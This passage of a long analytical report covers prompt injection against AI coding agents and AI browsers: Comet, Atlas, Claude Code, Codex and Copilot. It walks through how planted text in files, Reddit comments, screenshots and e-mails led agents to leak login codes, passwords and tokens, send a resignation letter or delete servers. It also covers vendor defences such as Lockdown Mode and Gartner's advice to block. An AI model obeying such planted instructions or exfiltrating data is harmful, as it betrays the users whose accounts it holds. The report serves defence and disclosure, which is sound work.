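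Forever found a malicious file of this kind on a customer's computer. The file was meant to make a coding agent install a harmful package, and Forever says its software blocked the attempt. Most of the attacks on business products described so far came from researchers, so this case is valuable evidence that criminals have tried the method. However, it is only one case, reported by a company that sells the protection. Nobody knows how the file reached the computer, though Forever suspects it came from a website.

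In Forever's tests, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. Codex first changed its own computer-wide settings, so the attacker's command also ran in later sessions on other projects. Claude Code often refused changes that looked wrong, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. That file got Claude Code to send its traffic through the attacker's server about half the time, which gave the attacker the user's login token.

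In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Forever compares the agents to a browser that displays a phishing page and is "working as designed", and does not describe their behaviour as a bug. So the researchers agree with the vendors that an agent obeying instruction files is doing what its users want, but they disagree about whether that settles the matter. Forever advises users to avoid starting an agent in the Downloads folder and to read any unfamiliar instruction file first.

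Vendors could do more here without removing the feature. Codex could ask for permission again when a new instruction file appears in a folder the user has already agreed to trust. That would not help with a project that was malicious from the start, but it would limit the user's permission to what she could have seen when she gave it.

### One mistake in four coding agents

Neither trust prompts nor the difficulty of stopping prompt injection can explain every flaw that vendors leave open. In September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR described an ordinary programming mistake in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the mistake concerns plugins, which add abilities to an agent and run with the same access as the employee who uses it.

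A plugin's author can change its code after a marketplace has reviewed it. To prevent a harmful change from reaching users, the marketplace records the reviewed version's hash, a long string of characters that identifies one saved version of the code. The agent then requests the version with that hash.

All four agents requested the right version but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the place where the plugin's code is stored could make the request return different code, while the record still looked correct. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so a user who had chosen a reviewed plugin could receive the attacker's code without doing anything.

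The attack works because the tool requests the right hash but doesn't check what it receives. No LLM has to follow a planted instruction, so this is not prompt injection. Against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack needs a hosting service that allows a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks like a hash. GitHub forbids such names, but Bitbucket and privately run servers allow them. Gemini CLI had a separate weakness with the same result.

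AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. Anthropic and OpenAI released patches. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot by 18 September, when the article was published. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and advised users to move to Antigravity, a newer agent without this plugin system.

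Google's decision is defensible if it no longer wants to maintain the product, but it protects only people who switch away from their existing copies. Microsoft, by contrast, repaired Microsoft 365 Copilot centrally, so the fixes reached even customers who had never heard of the flaws.

AIR has a commercial interest, since it runs a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected. Its claim that this is the first supply chain vulnerability among AI agents also seems too broad, given the harmful update to Amazon's Q extension a year earlier. But the mistake is clear and has a known fix, which is to compare the version received with the version requested. Two of the four vendors had not made that fix about three months after AIR told them. Slow repairs to prompt injection flaws may therefore reflect a vendor's priorities as well as the difficulty of the problem.

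### Who has to supply the protection

Prompt injection fits less well into a system built for individual bugs. Yang and colleagues quote a public OpenAI policy on reports about model safety, which says that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a reasonable description of a model that sometimes follows the wrong text. The quoted sentence does not assign the problem to anyone else or require developers to build their own guardrails. But if the model's maker cannot fix the problem directly, developers who connect the model to mail or code have to limit the damage themselves.

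About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts in Yang and colleagues' tests contained an instruction not to reveal them. Their developers had noticed the risk, but the most readily available defense did not work. Some of the prompts contained access keys for other services.

Some of the work may be better done by the makers of agent frameworks. In the e-mail study, Wu and colleagues blame their attack's success on the toolkits, which check whether the agent may perform an action but not whether the mailbox is in the state that an e-mail describes. If the makers of the four frameworks added a check of the mailbox's state, applications that use those frameworks could benefit without each developer having to invent one. All four makers have acknowledged the problem, so their next releases will be a fair test of how seriously they take it.

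Leaving protection to the developer also assumes that the product enforces the developer's settings. Elad Meged of Novee Security found a case in which it did not while testing coding agents that automatically process bug reports and proposed changes from the public, with no person to mark a folder as trusted or approve a command. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that he set up Google's Gemini CLI as Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. The agent did not enforce one of the restrictions when it ran a command. Google published an advisory with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

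Anthropic accepted Meged's findings in Claude Code's automated workflow, paid him for them and released a series of patches. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, the company eventually assigned a CVE number. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he also learned from it where to look next. In the last round, he could still recover secrets without any connection to an outside server. They leaked through a combination of two steps that each seemed safe: the agent approved a harmless-looking command, and the workflow published its output by default.

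Meged considers Anthropic's fixes competent and its payments fair, but he objects that paying for one bypass at a time suggests the problem is solved each time, even when the same weakness keeps returning in another form. He prefers the title of Google's advisory, "Update to the Trust Model", because it describes the fault as part of the design.

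## AI browsers and OpenClaw: advice to companies to block them

In 2025, OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity each released a browser for everyday use with an AI agent built in. Perplexity released Comet in July and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October, according to Forcepoint's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*. On 1 December, the research firm Gartner told companies to block all such browsers.

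In 2023, Greshake asked vendors to hold back on LLM integrations, but they mostly continued. Gartner instead advised buyers, who can refuse a product without the vendor's agreement.

### One agent in every account

When a user logs in to a website, the site sends her browser a small piece of data called a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to that site to identify her, so she does not have to enter her password again. An employee may be logged in to her mail, the payroll system and her bank at the same time.

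Browsers keep these sessions apart with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site's pages from reading another site's pages. A malicious recipe site in one tab therefore cannot read the mail open in the next.

The policy does not stop an agent from reading pages and clicking on them as the user would. If text on the recipe site causes the LLM to open her mailbox, the browser attaches her cookie and the mail site receives an ordinary request from a logged-in user. The LLM can then type what it has read into a form on the recipe site. Because the LLM carried the text across, no code from the recipe site touched the mail page. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call the traditional protections "effectively useless" against this. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent.

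Such a browser has all of Willison's lethal trifecta. It has to submit web forms for tasks such as booking a flight, and an attacker can use those forms to send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot could not submit forms, so attackers had to smuggle data out through images. Some users also connect their mail, calendar and files to the agent. Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says in ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business* that an attacker then does not need to steal a password, because "the agent already has the keys".

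### Comet: an audit, a patch and a second patch

Perplexity knew of the danger before it launched Comet, because it had paid Trail of Bits to look for it. In April 2025, the auditors planted instructions on web pages. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarize one of these pages, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the auditors' server. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) includes a reply from Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, who says that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch."

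But on 25 July, in the same month as the launch, Brave reported a very similar attack. Chaikin had hidden an instruction behind a spoiler tag in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site. When a user asked Comet to summarise the discussion, the assistant looked up her e-mail address in her Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code and read the code in her Gmail. It then posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment, which let the attacker take over her Perplexity account. The attacker did not need to control Reddit, and a rule about image addresses would not have helped, because the assistant sent the data out through a public comment.

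Perplexity acknowledged the report and applied a first fix within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete a day later. The flaw appeared to be gone on 13 August, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests, however, showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

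Both companies could be right if Perplexity was referring to the exact attack and Brave to the type of attack. That would also reconcile Polley's statement with Brave's discovery. But customers would then have learned very little from the word "fixed", because they need to know whether any stranger's comment can make the browser open their mailbox, not just one particular comment.

*Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) describes how the security company LayerX made Perplexity's Comet browser consult its memory and the user's connected services, encode what it found and send it to an outside server. The encoding got the data past Perplexity's checks. Schneier, a security writer, regards prompt injection as a fundamental property of current LLMs.

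Brave reported a further flaw, in Comet, on 1 October. Users could take a screenshot and ask Comet's assistant about it, and the assistant followed instructions in the image that a person could not see. Brave gave notice on 2 October that it would publish the flaw, and did so on 21 October, according to its *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025). In Fellou, a smaller AI browser, the user only had to send the assistant to the attacker's page for the attack to work. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether either vendor had fixed its flaw, and wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category.

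Perplexity did add protection that autumn. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes a visible record of the assistant's steps and new controls over actions such as logging in and completing purchases. The company also built a prompt injection detector, BrowseSafe, and a test set of realistic web pages with banners, comments and hidden elements. According to *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents*, the detector reached an F1 score of about 0.91.

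F1 combines two rates. Precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall, *R*, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

If the two rates were equal, a score of 0.91 would mean the detector missed 9 attacks in 100. A persistent attacker could still get through, and Perplexity says the detector needs confirmations and other safeguards alongside it.

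### Atlas and an "unsolved security problem"

OpenAI launched Atlas on the day Brave published its screenshot findings. In the browser's "agent mode", ChatGPT clicks through pages for the user. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote at the launch that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources exploiting it (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). In a passage quoted by Willison, Stuckey wrote that attackers might, for example, try to sway the agent's choice of product or steal e-mail or credentials.

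OpenAI's statement was more candid than Slack's or Salesforce's first answers, and OpenAI made it before anyone forced it to. It also means OpenAI released the product knowing it could not promise to protect its users.

The guardrails Stuckey listed were adversarial testing, training that rewards the model for ignoring planted instructions, and systems for detecting attacks. Atlas also had a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. This is much stronger protection, because an agent that is not logged in to a mailbox cannot read it, whatever instructions a web page contains. But the mode also removes much of the reason for having an agent in one's own browser. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

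"Watch Mode" was meant to keep users aware of what the agent was doing on sensitive sites. Willison, whom Nolan quotes, thought the main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch the agent carefully at all times, and he found the risks "insurmountably high". People hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else, and some attacks are hard to notice. In one early demonstration, the agent clicked a button on a web page that silently replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which would do harm when the user later pasted it.

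### An attacker that OpenAI trained

On 22 December, two months after launching ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), also describes how the company tries to find attacks before outsiders do.

OpenAI trained an LLM to act as the attacker. The LLM writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. This method suits the task because the agent may take dozens of steps to complete a harmful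 action, and the outcome is clear only at the end.

In one attack found this way, a planted e-mail told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail and sent the letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the resignation attempt and warned the user.

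OpenAI has one advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. The attacker also found strategies that were missing from OpenAI's human testing and from outside reports. But training against known attacks may teach the agent to resist only those attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspected of the models they tested. OpenAI could settle this by publishing success rates for fresh attacks before and after an update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

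OpenAI advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests, and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action their e-mails need. The advice is sensible, but employers cannot easily tell whether staff follow it.

### What Gartner told companies to do

Three weeks before that post, Gartner published "Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now" by Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. It defines an AI browser by two features, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. One is a sidebar that summarises, searches or translates web content using the browser developer's own AI service. The other is the ability to navigate websites and complete tasks on them by itself, especially where the user is logged in.

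The note gives several reasons for a block besides prompt injection. The sidebar can send open tabs, browsing history and page contents to the developer's cloud service. The agent may make expensive mistakes without any attacker involved, such as booking the wrong flight, and it may enter an employee's password on a phishing site. Employees might also have the browser complete their compulsory security training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

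Even a perfect defence against injection would not remove the risks from the flight bookings and the cloud service, so it might not be enough to end a block. Gartner thought it unlikely that anyone would eliminate all the risks, and said that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to keep blocking for longer. Understanding the risks would take "years, not months", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*.

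The advice to block AI browsers allows exceptions. A company can first assess the AI service behind a browser and, if it finds the security acceptable, allow the browser and teach employees to keep sensitive material out of open tabs. In *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, published in Computer Weekly in January 2026, Xu recommends blocking the browsers for now and piloting them once they are more secure and reliable. The pilots should involve staff who understand AI well and low-risk tasks without sensitive data or critical applications. Pilot users should stop the agent if it behaves oddly, and the company should switch off data retention and decide whether the browser may connect to its e-mail. Xu (2026) gave Japanese readers the same advice on 20 February in *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由*.

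These conditions are more practical than anything in Greshake's essay, but the main one is vague. Xu wants companies to block the tools until they mature and "robust safeguards are proven", but doesn't name a test that would prove them. A buyer could set its own test, for example that independent testers with a fixed budget fail to get data out of a logged-in session.

One of his exceptions, Microsoft's Edge, is also questionable. He suggests that if Edge gained more agent functions, it would be an attractive option for companies that already keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365. That would address the worry about sending data to an unfamiliar cloud service, but not prompt injection, because a stranger's web page is no more trustworthy in Edge than in another browser.

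### The objections, and what the objectors sell

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* argues that the browser is the wrong thing to ban, because agents are already in Microsoft 365, Slack, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and companies that ban the Comet browser will not also ban Word. Gartner's definition of an AI browser also makes a ban difficult. By Thurrott's reading, Edge, which comes with Windows, already met the definition in December 2025, and Google was adding agent functions to Chrome, so a company that applied it strictly would soon have had few mainstream browsers left.

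The attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Now Assist support the first half of this argument, since blocking Comet would have prevented none of them. Blocking Comet can still reduce a company's exposure, though. Agentforce works with a company's customer records, whereas a browser agent can reach every site where an employee is logged in, including ones the company has never reviewed. A company can reasonably block the product with the widest reach while it decides what to do about the others.

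The article also says that an employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot leaks as much as one who uses an AI browser's sidebar. That is fair for data sent to the cloud service, but the prompt injection risk is different, because a chatbot in a separate tab that holds only pasted text cannot open the employee's mailbox.

Then there is the worry that staff will go around a block. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies", and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Gartner's own note allows for that, so he and Gartner differ mostly about what a company should do before the assessment. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security expects people to try AI browsers at home and bring the habit to work through personal devices and synchronised browser settings, according to Alger (2025), in *Should Organizations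 Block AI Browsers?*

Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* reports figures from the security company Cyberhaven showing that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with Atlas installed in October 2025, the month it came out. The share was 67% in technology, 50% in pharmaceuticals and 40% in finance. A large company is counted even if only one employee installed Atlas, though at some companies up to 10% of staff were using it. These employees installed it before Gartner published its advice, so the figures show that a policy may come too late to prevent installation. They don't measure how many employees would defy one.

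Nearly everyone in this argument has a product to sell. Security Boulevard's article ends by recommending AI security tools, including Lakera and Prompt Security. KnowBe4 sells security training, which is roughly what a company needs if it allows a risky tool. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Browsers* promotes the company's Prisma Browser, and an extension for other browsers, as a way to let employees explore AI tools while keeping business data isolated.

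Not all vendors oppose the block. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, saw good reason for caution and wanted strict limits on which sites an AI browser can reach. Barr also welcomed the advice. He said a browser used for sensitive work should at least be independently audited and allow its built-in extensions to be disabled. A buyer could check these requirements more easily than Gartner's "robust safeguards".

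Gartner has its own stake, since it advises the companies that choose between these products. Mirolyubov and Watts also co-wrote its February 2026 guide to "secure enterprise browsers", which companies manage centrally. In the guide, which Palo Alto Networks distributes, Gartner reports that client enquiries about such browsers roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Blocking AI browsers helps to sell secure enterprise browsers, though none of this makes the advice wrong.

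### OpenClaw: an agent outside the browser

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, and some companies and public authorities restricted its use. It runs on the user's computer, can work with the user's files and accounts, and can take instructions through chat apps. The case for blocking it is similar to the case for blocking Comet, because text from a stranger can reach an agent that has the user's privileges.

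OpenClaw does not fit Gartner's definition of an AI browser, so a rule that lists Comet and Atlas would not cover it. A company that wants to keep such agents away from its data would do better to block any software that can read outside content, use an employee's accounts, and act without approval.

Open-source software also changes who can repair a flaw. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, and a vendor can withdraw a product. With an open-source agent, anyone can keep running an old or altered copy, and each user chooses what to connect to it. The advantage is that a security team can read the code to see exactly which permissions the agent has, though it cannot tell from the code what the LLM will do with the next e-mail.

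### How the browsers fared in 2026

Testing in 2026 gave companies little reason to unblock AI browsers. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that in June, LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when the article was published.

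The security company Zenity presented a broader test at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. Its researchers planted text in calendar invitations, e-mails and social media posts, which an outsider can easily send or publish. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* lists what the researchers then made the agents do.

| Product | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Comet | Took over a PC after receiving a calendar invitation; stole every password in a 1Password account and changed its master password |
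| ChatGPT Atlas | Had a cheap Amazon order exchanged for an Xbox; made private code repositories public |
| Claude's browser extension | Sent phishing e-mails; waited for one-time codes to arrive by e-mail and logged in with them |
| Edge with Copilot | Opened a malicious site that ran malware in the background |
| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted a user's servers at Amazon Web Services |

Google was the only one of the five vendors to patch everything Zenity reported, and it paid the researchers $1,000. The others said they could not reproduce some flaws, did not think them worth fixing, or had seen them before. Perplexity did fix the flaw that gave Comet access to files on the PC. The researchers could not get Gemini to access local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address.

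Eight months later, these results support Gartner's caution, including about Edge, which Xu had singled out as a likely exception. They also show a drawback of treating all AI browsers as one category. If Chrome resists attacks better and Google fixes the flaws researchers find, a buyer who blocks every AI browser doesn't reward Google for that work, and other vendors have less reason to follow Google's example.

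Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told the audience that the agents behave this way by design. He considers instructions to the model mostly useless as protection and wants boundaries enforced in ordinary code. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how a malicious browser extension could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. This attack works only if the user first installs the malicious extension, so a company that already controls extensions has a defence.

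By then OpenAI had decided to discontinue Atlas, which had only ever been available on macOS. In July it announced that the browser would close on 9 August, less than a year after launch (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browsers had proved harder than building the functions into the one they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. OpenAI did not give security as a reason.

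As Gartner's critics had predicted, the agent functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, which gained a full browser, and into a Chrome extension. A company that had blocked Atlas by name would have needed a rule on extensions to keep much the same agent out of Chrome a few months later. TechTarget's *Evaluating browser security in the AI search era* describes businesses that were already using several browsers for different levels of risk and enforcing stricter controls on AI features and extensions, although several of the experts it quotes work for security vendors.

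Comet kept growing and reached Android and iOS in 2026. Users later filed a class action against Perplexity in a California federal court. They allege that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off the assistant's access to their browsing history, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. Such addresses can contain search terms, account numbers or passwords. The court has not yet tested the claim, which concerns Gartner's other main reason for blocking AI browsers, the data they send to their makers in normal use, rather than prompt injection.

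## Features that vendors delayed, restricted or shipped switched off

Gartner addressed its advice to buyers because vendors had already released their AI browsers. In a few cases, however, Microsoft and OpenAI postponed a product, shipped it switched off, or offered a mode with fewer abilities. Prompt injection was the reason for Microsoft's caution about agents in Windows and for ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, but not for the delay of Windows Recall.

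### Windows Recall and its unprotected data

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers. Recall regularly takes screenshots and analyses them on the computer so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to offer a preview to all owners of these PCs from 18 June, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024).

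MSPoweruser reported in *Microsoft hits pause on Recall feature for Copilot+ PCs* that security experts had warned hackers could exploit Recall to get at sensitive data. The blogger Wynne, in *Microsoft recalls Recall*, described the feature as constantly saving screenshots to a "clear text database", meaning an unencrypted one. Microsoft described the screenshots themselves as encrypted. But on 7 June it announced that it had also encrypted the search index, and that Windows would decrypt the screenshots only when users proved their identity. This suggests that, in the original design, malicious software running while a user was logged in could have read the index and perhaps the screenshots.

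The flaw was unprotected storage, not prompt injection. A thief would have needed access to the computer, but would not have had to get an LLM to follow malicious instructions. Encrypting the data and checking who is asking for it was a well-known remedy.

Microsoft made two other changes on 7 June. Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, and they would have to enrol in Windows Hello, Windows' biometric sign-in, and prove they were present before searching their history. Company administrators could stop Recall from saving pictures but could not switch it on for employees.

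On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed Recall's general preview and planned to release it first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. The new PCs went on sale without their main AI feature, and Microsoft gave no date for adding it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft postpones Windows Recall after major backlash*. Microsoft was still adding security assurances to the same post on 31 October. The Insider preview at first covered only Copilot+ PCs with Qualcomm processors. Recall was optional, and users could remove it from Windows, according to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*.

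Criticism before the launch had an effect, and it came at a good time, because no customer had yet organised any work around Recall. Microsoft had already promised the main protections for 18 June before it postponed the launch, so the delay did not produce them. The extra months let volunteers test them before the feature reached ordinary buyers.

Recall's delay is a good precedent for holding back a product while the vendor fixes a flaw it knows how to fix. It is less helpful for prompt injection, because nobody has an equivalent fix to finish during a delay.

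### Agents in Windows, off by default

In 2025, Microsoft started building agents into Windows. Its Copilot Actions feature lets an agent work with a user's files and click, type and scroll in their apps. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) warned that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions". (UI elements are the parts of a program that appear on the screen.) It said this could lead to stolen data or newly installed malware.

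A month later, on 17 November, Microsoft reported that it was gradually rolling out Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders. The agent features depend on a setting that is off by default, and only an administrator of the computer can turn it on. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains the setting and the protections behind it.

The main protection is a separate Windows account for each agent. Windows already controls which account can open which folder, so it can apply the same rules to the agent whatever the LLM outputs. The agent also runs in its own session, with its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop. Microsoft chose this design because it is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one.

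An agent can get access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Windows Latest (2025) notes that this should keep agents out of system directories, stores of login credentials, and the folders where apps keep their data. If a planted instruction tells the agent to copy saved passwords from one of those stores, Windows can block the copying, which is an improvement on giving the agent all of the employee's access.

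But an attacker may not need the password store. Private work is often in Documents, and files from strangers arrive in Downloads. The agent can also use any app installed for all users, often including a web browser. All three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta can therefore be present within the separate account's permissions. The account limits what an injection can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses the permitted folders as the user intended.

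The first version also fell short of Microsoft's stated goal that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. With the setting on, Windows gave an agent that needed the six folders read and write access to all of them, and users could restrict this only by turning the setting off. Later preview builds ask for consent and let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Each choice still covers all six folders, so a user can't give an agent access to Pictures but not Documents.

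Reporters noticed that Microsoft was releasing the feature while warning users about it. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes Microsoft's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". PC Gamer wrote that Microsoft had mitigations only "up to a point", because switching the feature on enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Tom's Hardware welcomed Microsoft's decision not to force the feature on users, but added "(yet)".

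The complaint about shared computers is fair, because one administrator can accept the risk for colleagues who never saw the warning. The advice to understand the implications is also hard for users to follow, since security researchers cannot say how often a given agent will follow a planted instruction. Still, it is reasonable to release something with this weakness as a preview for volunteers. The preview exposed fewer people than a general launch would have, and the consent controls arrived while the features were still in preview.

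In June 2026, Microsoft's support page still described the setting as a preview that was off by default, although the last update it listed was from December 2025. Microsoft promised more detailed security and privacy controls before general release, but not a solution to prompt injection, so the preview could end with the weakness still there.

### What ChatGPT loses in Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's connected features already had many users. OpenAI took a different approach by keeping them on and letting cautious customers switch off a whole group of them. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the option on 13 February for four plans used by companies, schools, healthcare organisations and teachers. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers manage themselves.

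Lockdown Mode limits how ChatGPT can send requests to the outside world. The table lists the restrictions given on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, as of early December 2026, and the kind of leak each can prevent.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode | Leak it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date | Private data in the address of a page that ChatGPT requests |
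| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Private data in an image address, as in the inbox example |
| Deep research, which gathers material from many sources | Off | Private data in requests made during a long search |
| Agent mode | Off | Data typed into a form or posted on a website |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | The user cannot approve network access | A program that sends the data itself |
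| File downloads for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files | Private data in the address of a requested file |

The rules for connected apps depend on the account. In June, the mode let personal accounts use data that ChatGPT had already copied from another service, but blocked live access and any action that changed something there, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. By December, the help page said the mode blocks live access and such actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". A user can't tell from this wording which actions remain available.

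In workspaces that a company manages, an administrator decides which apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode, which doesn't automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises administrators to ask who could see the result of an action. Writing in a private record creates less risk than commenting on a public page, where an attacker can read the comment. This is the right question for the Jira case described at the start, in which the LLM wrote credentials into a comment that outsiders could see. But to answer it, an administrator has to know the visibility settings of every connected service.

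### Why a missing function is safer than a filtered one

A filter has to decide whether a particular text or address is dangerous, and an attacker can keep trying until it decides wrongly. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then:

`P = 1 − 0.95^n`

The attacker has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 50. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Someone who learns from each failure will do better, and someone who resends the same blocked text may do worse. In both cases, the chance of at least one success grows with more attempts.

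If ChatGPT can't make live web requests, an attacker can't use them to steal data, however many times they try. The LLM may follow the planted instruction every time and write the secret into a web address, but no request carries it to the attacker's server. OpenAI says it disables some features entirely because it can't otherwise give strong guarantees for them.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, liked the design for this reason. Of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, he thought outside communication was by far the easiest to restrict without making an LLM product much less useful. An assistant needs access to private files to help with private work, and it has to read content from outsiders to summarise an inbox. He also considered it crucial that no AI system judges whether to apply the restrictions, because an attacker could fool that system too.

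The guarantee holds only if the code does what the vendor thinks it does. Microsoft stated in its documentation that the Copilot sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but researchers got data out of it in 2026. OpenAI accordingly promises only to reduce the risk substantially, and warns that data could still leave through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features, or new techniques.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't prevent false answers. OpenAI acknowledges that a planted instruction in an uploaded file can still change what ChatGPT writes. The mode would be little help against an attack like Måløy's, which altered the figures in a financial report without sending any data out.

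Two exceptions weaken the mode. It does not affect network access in Codex, which has its own settings for permitted websites. Users of personal and self-managed business accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient when someone needs live search results, but the chats in which people want the disabled functions may also be the ones that bring in outside material. An attacker could also use an injection to ask the user to turn the mode off, perhaps by claiming that a file will not open otherwise.

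### Who is supposed to need it

In February, OpenAI said that most users did not need Lockdown Mode, which it had designed for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. By December, the help page described the intended users more broadly, as people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. Taken literally, that could include almost any company, since most keep personnel records.

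The broader description fits the attacks better. Anyone can e-mail a recruiter or a support worker, whose job requires opening files from strangers and whose assistant may have access to private records. Their exposure depends on what ChatGPT can read and where it can send data, and little on their rank, although an attacker looking for one particular secret may well target an executive.

Willison also concluded from the option's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. In a post that Willison quotes, Stuckey said the mode reduces functionality somewhat but that the trade-off is worthwhile for people at elevated risk. That position is coherent if most users face little danger, but OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how often the default settings fail.

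For everyone else, OpenAI mostly relied on labels. It began marking certain functions in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex as "Elevated Risk" because the industry had not yet fully addressed the dangers of connecting them to the network. In Codex, for example, the label appears beside the setting that gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of when such access is appropriate. Labelled functions remain available, and users decide whether to use them. OpenAI says it will remove a label once security has improved enough for general use. That condition, like Gartner's for unblocking AI browsers, does not specify a test.

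OpenAI named no attack that prompted either measure. It cited the growing number of connections between ChatGPT and other services, which it had largely created itself. The mode does reduce the ways data can leave, but for customers who don't switch it on, the announcement changed only the warnings they see.

### GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions without an attacker

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable line of models. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that the confirmation came a day before OpenAI's developer conference.

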